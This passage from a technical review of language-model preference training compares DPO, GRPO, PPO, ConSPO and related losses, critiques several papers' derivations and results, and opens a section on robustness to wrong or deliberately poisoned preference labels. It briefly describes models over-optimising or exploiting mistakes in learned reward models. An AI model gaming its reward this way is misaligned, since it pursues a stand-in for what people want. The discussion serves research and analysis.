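The experiments used Llama 7B. GPT-4 compared pairs of responses, and people judged the cases where it declared a tie or changed its answer when the responses were swapped. The contrastive version beat ordinary PPO by 32.4% to 14.7% on harmlessness and by 36.7% to 30.6% on a safety dataset. The reported leads on helpfulness and summarisation were larger, but the table contains mistakes. The summarisation percentages add up to 103, and the helpfulness result against PPO is identical to the summarisation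 result against DPO. GPT-4 alone also favoured the method on all four datasets, so it is easier to believe that the method is better than that its leads are as large as reported.

### GRPO: contrast within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also compares rewards with a baseline, but takes the baseline from responses the current model has just written. DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 and used it to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In that kind of training, a program usually checks the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

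Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that algorithms of this family differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage, meaning how much better a response is than average. PPO uses a value function for this. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and standardises their rewards:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of the rest, with limits on each update and a KL penalty. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that when rewards are 0 or 1 and a share $p$ of the group is correct, each correct response has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each incorrect one has an advantage of $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$.

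| Correct responses out of 16 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect | Total push in each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 0.242 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.433 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.500 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.433 |

A rare success gets a strong push up, and a rare failure a strong push down. The totals always balance, so, leaving out the limits on updates and the KL penalty, the objective for one prompt is

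$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\Big(\text{mean}_{\text{correct}}\,\rho(y)-\text{mean}_{\text{incorrect}}\,\rho(y)\Big),\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the responses. This is a contrastive objective with $\rho$ as the score. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites it as a sum over every pairing of a correct with an incorrect response, so a group with 4 correct and 12 incorrect responses contains 48 pairs. At the start of an update, as *MulFeRL* (2026) shows, the gradient is a positive multiple of the average log-probability gradient of the correct responses minus that of the incorrect ones.

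There is no contrast unless a group contains both correct and incorrect responses. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of a hard question for which all eight responses are wrong, so the group contributes nothing to the update.

### How close GRPO is to DPO

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that the gradients of GRPO and DPO have the same form when rewards are 0 or 1 and there are no limits on updates. Each is a weighted sum over pairs of responses, where each pair contributes the preferred response's log-probability gradient minus the rejected one's. The two gradients differ only in the weights, which are always positive.

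DPO, though, gives a pair less weight as its margin grows, while GRPO's weight at the start of an update depends only on how many responses in the group are correct. When rewards can take any value, GRPO's treatment of a pair also depends on the rewards of the other responses in the group. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) considers four responses with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. In a group containing only the top two, their advantages are 1 and −1, so GRPO lowers the probability of the second. In a group of all four, the second response is above average, so GRPO raises its probability, and the gap between the top two advantages falls from 2 to about 0.9. DPO's treatment of a pair doesn't depend on any third response, so the two methods are not equivalent.

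Contrastive learning and RLHF come closest when each group has two responses. *It Takes Two* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRPO with pairs matched GRPO with groups of 16, using an eighth of the responses and over 70% less training time. A pair contributes only if exactly one response is correct, which happens with probability $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's chance of answering the prompt correctly. The average weight on a prompt is then $p(1-p)$, compared with about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a large group, so pairs put relatively less weight on the hardest and easiest prompts. For example, a prompt the model gets right 10% of the time counts 36% as much as one it gets right half the time, compared with 60% in a large group.

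### ConSPO

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) criticises GRPO using its contrastive form. GRPO's score is the ratio of a response's probability under the current model to its probability under the previous one, limited in size, so the objective can improve without the correct responses becoming more likely than the incorrect ones. GRPO also gives every correct response in a group the same weight, however well the model already separates it from the incorrect ones, and gives all the incorrect responses another shared weight.

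The paper's alternative, ConSPO (contrastive sequence-level policy optimisation), scores a response by its average log-probability per token, $s$, and applies InfoNCE to each correct response in turn, with all incorrect responses as its negatives. It maximises

$$\frac{1}{N^+}\sum_{i=1}^{N^+}\tau\log\frac{e^{(s_i^+-m)/\tau}}{e^{(s_i^+-m)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{N^-}e^{s_j^-/\tau}}$$

where $N^+$ and $N^-$ count the correct and incorrect responses and $m$ is a target margin that grows early in training. The next table gives average scores, in per cent, on seven mathematics benchmarks, or four for Llama 3.2. The "best rival" is the strongest other method tested, excluding GRPO.

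| Model | Before training | GRPO | Best rival | ConSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.0 | 42.8 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.7 | 55.1 | 55.4 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.8 | 49.1 | 49.9 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 18.4 | 30.3 | 31.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.9 | 27.4 | 28.6 | 29.2 |

ConSPO leads on all five models. The paper attributes this to the softmax concentrating on hard negatives, but that is probably not the reason. The experiments set the temperature to 10, which makes the loss treat the negatives almost equally. For example, an incorrect response whose average log-probability is 0.3 higher than another's is pushed down only 3% more strongly.

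A more likely cause is the weight on each prompt. When the scores are nearly equal on this scale, ConSPO's total weight on a prompt is about $N^-/(N^-+1)$, where $N^-$ is the number of incorrect responses. In a group of 16, that is 0.94 with one correct response and 0.89 with eight, while GRPO's totals are 0.242 and 0.5. ConSPO therefore puts relatively more weight on hard prompts. Replacing InfoNCE with GRPO's difference of averages, which also restores GRPO's weights, cut the 1.5B model's score from 44.4 to 42.7.

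The target margin gives a rough idea of the noise in the results. The margin never exceeds 0.01, so after division by the temperature it changes an exponent by at most 0.001 and has almost no effect on the gradient. Removing it still lowered the average by 0.3 points, and keeping it fixed lowered the average by 0.5. Differences of this size are probably due to chance, which makes the 0.6-point lead on Llama 3.2 unconvincing. The paper also reports each method's best performance across checkpoints tested every 100 steps.

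### RLHF as mutual-information maximisation

Lv and colleagues, whose MIO loss turned out to be NCA, argue more broadly that both RLHF and DPO maximise a lower bound on mutual information and are therefore forms of contrastive learning. ICML lists the paper under a new title, *The Secret Engine Behind RLHF*, with essentially the same abstract.

The mutual information between two variables is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent. The Donsker-Varadhan formula expresses it as a search over functions $T$, called critics:

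$$I(Y;Z)=\sup_T\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{joint}}[T]-\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{independent}}[e^{T}]\Big)$$

Any critic gives a lower bound on the mutual information. For example, two fair coins that always land the same way have mutual information $\log 2\approx0.693$. A critic that outputs 2 when the coins match and 0 otherwise gives a bound of 0.566. A larger output for matches brings the bound closer to 0.693.

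Lv and colleagues suppose that preferred responses come from a model $\pi^+$ and rejected ones from a model $\pi^-$. Each is a reweighted version of the reference model, with $\pi^+\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\alpha r}$. They want to maximise the mutual information between the trained model and $\pi^+$. Adding the rejected responses to the second term of the formula can only lower the bound, which becomes

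$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}[T]-\log\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}[e^T]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi^-}[e^T]\big)$$

With one response of each kind, this is $\log\sigma(T^+-T^-)$, which is the negative of the reward-model loss if $T$ is the reward. The paper then obtains DPO by setting $T=\log(\pi_\theta/\pi^+)$, and obtains the objective of RLHF's reinforcement learning stage by putting the same $T$ into the original formula.

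Mutual information needs a joint distribution, and the paper's appendix creates one by drawing a prompt and then a response from $\pi^+$. The trained model plays no part in the draw, so training can't change the mutual information. The "independent" responses also answer the same prompt. With both terms averaging over the same preferred responses, the bound can't exceed zero, because the average of $T$ is never more than the log of the average of $e^T$. Mutual information is never negative, so such a bound gives no information about it. The bound that van den Oord and colleagues proved for InfoNCE avoids this problem because their negatives don't depend on the context, whereas a rejected response depends on the prompt.

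DPO doesn't follow from the chosen critic either. That critic has $\pi^+$ in its denominator, where DPO has the reference model. The appendix tries to justify the change by defining the reward as $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. Substituting this into $\pi^+$ gives

$$T=(1-\alpha\beta)\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\log Z(x)\right)$$

The reference model now appears in the right place, but only because the argument assumed DPO's formula for the reward. The argument also makes the source of the preferred responses depend on the model in training, although the dataset is fixed. In RLHF's solution, $\alpha=1/\beta$, so the factor at the front is zero and the critic can't distinguish any two responses. If $\alpha$ is larger, the factor is negative and the loss favours the rejected response. Another appendix derives the best possible critic,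 which doesn't contain the trained model.

Deriving the reinforcement learning objective requires further approximations. The paper replaces the log of an average with the average of a log, which turns the second term into a KL divergence from $\pi^+$, and then replaces $\pi^+$ with the reference model. An appendix shows that the first replacement introduces little error when the probability ratios vary little. But that replacement raises the value of the expression, so the result is no longer a lower bound. The remaining reward term also averages over preferred responses, whereas RLHF averages over responses that the trained model generates.

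The part of the argument that holds up is the form of the loss, which doesn't need mutual information.

### Does RLHF add new capabilities?

Lv and colleagues also conclude that RLHF can't give a model reasoning abilities beyond those of its base model. They define a model as able to answer a question if it gives the correct answer a probability above zero. The ideal RLHF model reweights the reference model's probabilities, so an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero.

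A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so by this definition every language model, even one with random weights, can already answer every question. The conclusion is trivially true, and it would apply equally to supervised fine-tuning.

A meaningful version of the claim has to specify a sampling budget. If a model answers correctly with probability $p$, it succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose training raises $p$ from 0.001 to 0.3. With 10 attempts, the chance of success rises from 1% to 97%, which most people would call a new capability. With 5,000 attempts, the base model already succeeds 99.3% of the time. The interesting claim is that the trained model solves no problems that the base model can't, even with a large budget.

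This is closer to what Yue and colleagues reported in 2025. According to Lv and colleagues, they found that the reasoning paths of models trained by RLVR were mostly ones their base models could produce when sampled. That is an empirical finding about particular models, and a theorem about non-zero probabilities neither explains nor supports it.

The KL penalty limits how much RLHF can raise a model's success rate. With rewards of 0 and 1, the ideal RLHF model multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 22,000 when $\beta=0.1$. A success rate of 1 in 10,000 can then rise to 69%, but a rate of 1 in a billion can rise only to about 1 in 45,000.

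GRPO loosens this limit because it magnifies the advantage of rare successes. Mroueh shows that if each round of training reaches its optimum, then the success rate after round $n$ satisfies

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's success rate and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. With $\beta=1$ and negligible $\varepsilon$, a success rate of 20% rises to 75% after one round, drops to 72% and settles near 68%. Mroueh proves that any fixed point is above the starting rate, provided that rate is strictly between 0 and 1. A rate of exactly zero stays at zero.

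Real training improves success rates far less than the formula predicts. Mroueh trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with $\beta=0.1$, a setting where the formula predicts that a question's success rate will rise from 21% to almost 100% in one round. The average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. Questions that the model had never answered correctly barely improved, as the theory predicts for a rate of zero. But he estimated these rates from 50 samples, so some may not have been zero. If the true success rate on a question is 1%, the model has a 61% chance of getting it wrong in all 50 attempts.

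If the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 has only a 0.16% chance of containing a correct response, so GRPO with groups that small will almost never learn from that question directly. The model can still improve on the question if what it learns from easier ones carries over. Mroueh's formula leaves out this effect because it treats each question separately. This transfer is one way training could take a model beyond what its base model can do within a given budget.

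Higher average scores can't show whether training lets a model solve problems it never could before. ConSPO raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on problems from HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, from 0.9% to 8.0%, while GRPO raised it to 2.6%. But the model may only have become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Telling the two apart requires checking which problems each model solves at least once in many attempts.

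### RLHF as imitation learning

In a rival account, RLHF is a form of imitation. According to Lv and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues prove in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) that RLHF implicitly maximises the likelihood of the responses people prefer.

The derivation of DPO gives a reason to take this seriously. It shows that the reinforcement learning stage minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$, so it imitates the ideal model $\pi^*$, which nobody can sample from directly. This result is exact, whereas the mutual-information argument relies on approximations. Supervised fine-tuning on responses from $\pi^*$ would minimise the KL divergence in the opposite direction. Both objectives have the same optimum, but they lead to different results when the model can't match $\pi^*$ perfectly. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model to cover everything $\pi^*$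 might produce, while RLHF mainly pushes it to avoid responses that $\pi^*$ would rarely produce.

This account is compatible with a contrastive one, because a model can learn to imitate $\pi^*$ through contrastive updates. GRPO, for example, can do this by comparing correct with incorrect responses. Lv and colleagues claim that the contrastive and imitation objectives are equivalent. Their proof compares $\log\sigma(m)$ with $\log\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin, and shows that raising one lowers the other. But both expressions depend only on the margin. Imitating the preferred responses means making them more likely, and a growing margin doesn't guarantee that.

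The same paper tested DIL, a loss that Xiao and colleagues developed from the imitation account. It scored lower than DPO on five of eight benchmarks, higher on two and the same on one. This is a test of one loss, run by the developers of a competing method, and it does not settle whether imitation is the right way to describe RLHF.

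## Contrastive tuning and reinforcement learning compared

DPO and GRPO make similar updates, but they need different training setups and can produce different models. Most of the evidence comes from comparing DPO on fixed preference pairs with PPO on responses the model generates during training.

### What each method has to run

Iterative DPO falls between offline DPO and PPO. In each round, the current model writes several responses to each prompt, a preference model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains the model on those pairs. DP3O, a method from 2026, stays offline but first trains a preference model and uses its predictions alongside the original labels.

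| Method | Loss | Networks besides the model in training | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Contrastive | None | Fixed |
| Offline DPO | Contrastive | Reference model | Fixed |
| DP3O | Contrastive | Reference model, preference model | Fixed |
| Iterative DPO | Contrastive | Reference model, preference model | New each round |
| GRPO | Reinforcement learning | Reference model, reward model or answer checker | New throughout |
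| PPO | Reinforcement learning | Reference model, reward model, value function | New throughout |

Generating text is usually the slowest part of training. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model in 0.92 hours with offline DPO, 1.55 hours with DP3O and 2.67 hours with three rounds of iterative DPO.

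The difference is larger for agents that use outside services. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter agent that researches questions on the web. Each step took 20 to 30 minutes, and 50 steps cost about \$350 in search fees. They listed zero search fees for their offline training, but that figure excludes the searches their agents made while collecting the training data.

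Offline training can also require generating many responses in advance. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) had a model write 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts, or 1.28 million responses per language, before offline DPO began. However, developers can reuse such data for many training runs.

The table also shows why comparisons between DPO and PPO are hard to interpret. Switching from offline DPO to PPO changes the loss, replaces a fixed set of responses with ones the model generates during training, and adds a separate reward model. If PPO does better, any of these changes could be the reason.

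### DPO and PPO in 2024

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) compares the two methods on tasks ranging from dialogue to programming and reports that PPO outperformed DPO on all of them. PPO needed careful tuning, including normalised advantages, large batches and a reference model that is gradually updated towards the trained one. Updating the reference lets the trained model move further from its starting point than the fixed reference in the standard RLHF objective does, so this version of PPO doesn't optimise quite the same objective as DPO.

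Their best-known result is on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems. A 34-billion-parameter model trained with PPO solved 22.4% of the problems when it could submit ten of its 1,000 attempts at each problem. They compare this with 16.4% for AlphaCode, an older 41-billion-parameter system, so the comparison does not measure PPO's lead over DPO.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran a more closely matched comparison. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and used the same preference pairs for both methods. PPO's reward model learned from those pairs, and its prompts came from the same dataset. These are average scores on a suite of 11 benchmarks, on which the starting model scored 56.8:

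| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points. The choice of data mattered much more, with a gap of 6.3 points between DPO's best and worst results.

PPO's clearest advantage was in coding, where it beat DPO on every dataset and by 2.9 points on average. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety is less convincing because it comes entirely from the Chatbot Arena dataset. Training on that dataset lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, DPO was slightly safer on average. DPO also led by 2.5 points in truthfulness. In reasoning, PPO led by 1.3 points, perhaps because its models were far more likely to write out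 their steps.

A better reward model improved PPO only slightly. When Ivison and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of several samples, a 13-billion-parameter one raised the starting model's score by 5.8 points and a 70-billion-parameter one by 10.3. But switching from the smaller to the larger one in PPO raised the average score only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of that gain was in mathematics, where accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53% to 58%.

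*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, also found a clear advantage for online training. The paper reports that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained the gap by itself. Models trained offline were better than those trained online at telling the preferred response from the rejected one, but worse at writing responses. Likelihood displacement may be part of the reason.

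### Responses that the pairs don't cover

The DPO loss doesn't directly constrain the probability of responses that appear in no preference pair. Xu and colleagues give an extreme example with three possible responses. The reference model writes each of the first two half the time and never writes the third. The data contain one pair, in which the first is preferred to the second.

When the preference data only compares two responses and prefers the first, DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever the second has probability zero. A model that writes the first response 10% of the time and a third response 90% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that always writes the first. If the reference model never writes the third response, RLHF would never produce a model that does, because the KL penalty would be infinite.

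The example still works with a more realistic reference model that writes the third response once in 1,000 times. With $\beta=0.1$, the KL penalty is about 0.60 for the model that mostly writes the third response and 0.07 for the one that always writes the first. RLHF would favour the model that mostly writes the third response only if the reward model scored that response at least 0.59 above the first. The DPO loss is still the same for both models.

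DPO doesn't avoid the problem of flawed reward models either. Xu and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, every model PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, including any bad model PPO reaches by exploiting a mistake in the learned reward. But the theorem concerns only which models minimise the loss, and training that starts from the reference model may never get near the worst of them.

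In a small simulation, Xu and colleagues compared DPO and PPO using small networks trained on eight prompts with eight possible responses each. They left many responses out of the preference pairs. DPO raised the probability of one omitted response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some omitted responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

DPO needs preference pairs that cover any response the model might drift towards, whereas RLHF can work with pairs that cover responses near the reference model. Drawing the pairs from the model itself should help DPO by covering the responses the model tends to write. Xu and colleagues report that DPO improved when they reduced the mismatch between the model's outputs and the preference data.

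The *CROCO* experiments support this only weakly. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO on seven languages together. Its average score on EuroEval, a set of language benchmarks, rose by about 0.4 points when it was trained on pairs of its own responses and 0.2 points when it was trained on pairs written by aya-3B, a smaller model. The researchers attribute the difference to the source of the responses, not their quality. But aya-3B scores lower than EuroLLM-9B in all seven languages, so weaker responses could also explain the small gap.

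### Rewards may be easier to learn than behaviour

Iterative DPO trains a preference model on the original pairs and uses it to label new responses. It often beats DPO on the same pairs, even though the preference model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs it learned from. Zhang, Zhou and Cai argue that this is partly because preferences are easier to learn as a separate score than through the probabilities of whole responses.

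The experiments used Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. In place of human annotators, a reward model built on Mistral-7B labelled pairs from HH-RLHF according to the Bradley-Terry model and later evaluated the results. Two models then learned these preferences from the same starting point, with the same data and optimiser settings. One was an ordinary, explicit reward model, and the other was a DPO model, which predicts preferences through its implicit rewards.

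The explicit model's predictions were closer to the true preference probabilities than the DPO model's, and it was better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 new responses. A further test suggests that this is because it is less prone to fitting noise. When the team flipped labels at random, the DPO model could memorise them all, while the explicit model did no better than guessing. The explicit model outputs a single number, which gives it few ways to fit noise, whereas DPO can adjust the probability of every token in a response.

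DP3O uses the explicit model to replace DPO's all-or-nothing labels. If $m$ is the margin between implicit rewards and $\hat p$ is the explicit model's probability that people prefer the labelled response, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DP3O}}=-q\log\sigma(m)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-m),\qquad q=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the original label counts. With $\alpha=1$, the loss is the DPO loss, which keeps pushing the margin up. With $\alpha=0$ and $\hat p=0.7$, the loss is lowest at a margin of 0.85, so training reduces any larger margin.

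The table shows how often the 2.8-billion-parameter models' responses beat those of the starting model and the preferred responses in the dataset:

| Method | Win rate against starting model | Win rate against preferred responses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 78.62% | 47.90% | 63.26% |
| DP3O | 82.65% | 53.24% | 67.95% |
| Iterative DPO, two rounds | 78.01% | 45.66% | 61.84% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 84.30% | 61.09% | 72.69% |

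DP3O closes only about half of the gap between ordinary DPO and iterative DPO, although the paper's abstract calls DP3O's performance "comparable" to that of iterative DPO. The explicit preference model seems to account for that half, since DP3O did worse when its soft labels came from a DPO model instead, and two methods that soften every label by a fixed amount did worse than ordinary DPO. The rest of the gap most likely comes from iterative DPO's use of fresh responses.

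These experiments favour the explicit model in one respect, because the simulated preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model and came from a reward model of the same general kind. People's preferences may not have such a convenient form.

The improvement was smaller on larger models trained on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, DP3O's length-corrected win rate was 17.6% for Mistral 7B, compared with 15.1% for DPO, and 19.3% for Llama 3 8B, compared with 18.2% for DPO. The paper's figures for DPO, IPO and CPO are identical to those of Meng and colleagues. Their method, SimPO, reached 21.5% and 22.0% on the same two models without a preference model.

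### When a model can't fit the preferences

DPO and RLHF have the same optimum only if their networks can represent it. If they can't, the model is misspecified, and the two methods can fail in different ways.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 0. The reference model writes each a third of the time. The language model has only one adjustable number, $\theta$, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to $e^{2\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1. For example, $\theta$ might control length, with A too long and C too short. Raising $\theta$ makes B more likely relative to C, but it also makes A more likely relative to B.

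If 90% of the comparisons are between B and C and 10% are between A and B, DPO mostly learns that longer is better. With $\beta=1$ and plenty of data, it settles at $\theta=0.78$. The model then writes A 60% of the time, and B's probability drops from 33% to 28%. A flexible reward model would learn the correct rewards from the same comparisons. Reinforcement learning with those rewards would leave $\theta$ at zero, which is the best value for this language model.

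The advantage reverses if the reward model is the limited one. Suppose it can only make the reward rise or fall steadily with length, while the language model can represent any probabilities. The reward model then gives longer responses higher rewards, and the model trained with RLHF again writes A 60% of the time. A model trained with DPO, which doesn't use this reward model, would write B 58% of the time, the true optimum. Which method works better therefore depends on whether the reward or the behaviour is harder for its network to represent.

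Real networks are far more flexible than this, so misspecification could matter much less for them. But the example shows one way a separate reward model can help even when it learns from the same pairs.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means pursuing a stand-in for people's preferences past the point where it still reflects them. In RLHF, the stand-in is the reward model.

DPO has no separate reward model, but its implicit reward is also a stand-in for human preferences, learned from limited data. This may explain why longer training made the summaries worse in experiments by both Tang and colleagues and Pipano and colleagues.

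Fresh responses help only if the reward model scores them correctly, and it failed to do so for the friendly, empty replies in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. In addition to using a KL penalty, developers can update the reward model with new comparisons as the language model changes.

### Fresh responses in 2026

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) independently re-implemented Direct Nash Optimization, a form of iterative DPO that Rosset and colleagues proposed in 2024. The method is meant to avoid the Bradley-Terry assumption that each response has a reward that determines how often people prefer it to another. No set of rewards can describe people's choices if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Direct Nash Optimization instead treats training as a game between two models, won by the one that writes the preferred response. The goal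 is a Nash equilibrium, a model that wins at least half the time against any other.

The practical version only approximates this. In each of three rounds, the current model writes several responses to each prompt. GPT-4o rates them together with a response of its own, and DPO trains the model on the pairs whose ratings differ enough. Later rounds also reuse some pairs from earlier ones.

On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as both the judge and the opponent, the length-corrected win rate rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B Instruct. These results come from single runs on models from 2023 and 2024, and GPT-4o may favour models that have learned from it. Tsai and colleagues addressed part of this concern by replacing GPT-4o as the annotator with larger open models from the same families. With GPT-4o still as the judge, the gain was 62% as large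 for Llama and 82% as large for Mistral.

Varying the number of fresh responses per prompt from one to seven changed the win rate by at most 2.1 points. Removing the teacher's responses, removing earlier pairs, and keeping only pairs in which the teacher's response won each lowered it by 6 to 10 points. Much of the gain therefore seems to depend on a stronger model's responses, but the model also benefits when some of its own responses are preferred. These tests don't isolate the value of fresh responses, because every version still used some.

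Tsai and colleagues cite a finding by Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) that updating the response generator only every few steps worked as well as fully online training and much better than offline training. If that holds generally, developers can get most of the benefit of fresh responses at a lower cost.

In the *CROCO* experiments, by contrast, offline DPO improved EuroLLM-9B by about 0.6 points on Danish benchmarks, while online DPO left it within 0.2 points of its starting score. Both used the same external reward model. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott suggest that online training amplified the reward model's biases because the language model kept adapting to the reward scores.

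This comparison does not isolate the effect of using fresh rather than fixed responses. The offline pairs also came from EuroLLM-9B, sampled before training, and the offline run had 64 responses per prompt to choose from, compared with 16 for the online run. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge and comprehension, and Ivison and colleagues found that preference training barely changes factual knowledge. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott describe their result as only suggestive.

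In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) compared three methods for reducing social bias in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. The method they label DPO is in fact IPO. The first column gives the toxicity (lower is better) of the model's writing on BOLD, a set of prompts about social groups. The second gives the share of ambiguous questions on which the model correctly declined to guess.

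| Training | Toxicity | Correctly declined to guess |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0293 | 27.5% |
| IPO, offline | 0.0222 | 28.2% |
| PPO | 0.0268 | 30.0% |
| GRPO, groups of two | 0.0243 | 27.8% |
| GRPO, groups of four | 0.0140 | 31.2% |

PPO beat IPO on one test and lost on the other, and GRPO with groups of two lost to IPO on both. Fresh responses alone therefore didn't guarantee an advantage. The kind of feedback also differed, because IPO, the offline method, learned from prewritten responses, while PPO and GRPO learned from a reward model. Reddy and colleagues credit GRPO's comparison of responses within a group, but a group of four also gives the model twice as many responses to learn from as a group of two. In *It Takes Two*, however, GRPO with groups of two matched GRPO with groups of 16.

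Offline training can compete with reinforcement learning for research agents when the data are good. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 examples of web research, then ran DPO on 21,000 pairs of the fine-tuned model's own attempts. The resulting agent, OffSeeker, beat WebExplorer-8B, an agent trained with reinforcement learning, on three of six benchmarks and lost on the other three. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning, and DPO added an average of only 2.2 points.

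The two agents had different training data, so comparing them doesn't show that DPO can replace reinforcement learning. The effect of reinforcement learning varies widely in the results that Zhou and colleagues collected from other projects. It raised the scores of WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, by 6.7 to 15.8 points over its fine-tuned version on four benchmarks. For DeepDive-9B, the change ranged from a drop of 0.6 points to a gain of 3.

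### What developers use now

Many developers of open models now use both kinds of training. The Olmo 3 team starts with supervised fine-tuning, continues with DPO and finishes with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. This order makes sense because the earlier stages can raise the success rate, which leaves GRPO with fewer groups in which every response is wrong. A checking program is also harder to exploit than a reward model trained on comparisons, though people can't write one for matters of taste.

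Research agents often follow a similar pattern. Of the eight other projects that Zhou and colleagues list, six combine offline and online training, one uses only offline training, and one uses only online training.

Some released models still stop at DPO. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on Arabic-centred models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, describes supervised fine-tuning on more than 20 million examples followed by DPO on over 200,000 pairs. To make new pairs, the model answered a prompt, and a stronger language model criticised the answer and supplied a preferred one. The developers report that adding more fine-tuning data had stopped improving the model's ability to follow complex instructions, but that DPO improved it in both English and Arabic.

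The report's introduction also lists GRPO as part of the training, but according to a footnote, the team only experimented with it and didn't use it in the released models. *Jais 2* names Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among other open models whose developers made DPO a key training stage.

Closed laboratories disclose little about how they train models on human preferences. In 2024, Xu and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT and Claude were trained with PPO, but outsiders can't tell how much these companies now rely on PPO or on contrastive losses.

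## Robustness to wrong labels, poisoned data and new prompts

Preference data contains mistakes, and the people who supply it can also corrupt it on purpose. Even with perfect labels, a model will receive prompts unlike those it trained on, including requests for harmful content. A loss can be robust to one of these problems but not another. For example, a correction that works against random labelling mistakes hardly helps against deliberately wrong labels.

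### How a flipped label affects training

Suppose a labeller picks the worse response, so the pair is flipped in the data. Let the margin $m$ be the implicit reward of the truly better response minus that of the worse one. The DPO loss for a correctly labelled pair is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and training raises the margin with weight $\sigma(-m)$. Flipping the label changes the loss to $\log(1+e^{m})$, so training lowers the margin with weight $\sigma(m)$.

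Before training, the margin $m$ is zero, and correctly labelled and flipped pairs both have a weight of 0.5. Once the model has learned a margin of 3, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.047. A flipped pair has a weight of 0.953, about 20 times as much, because the loss treats it like a correctly labelled pair that the model ranks wrongly.

If a share $\varepsilon$ of otherwise unanimous labels is flipped, and the pairs are similar enough that the model gives them all the same margin, the two pushes balance when

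$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m)=\varepsilon\,\sigma(m),\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

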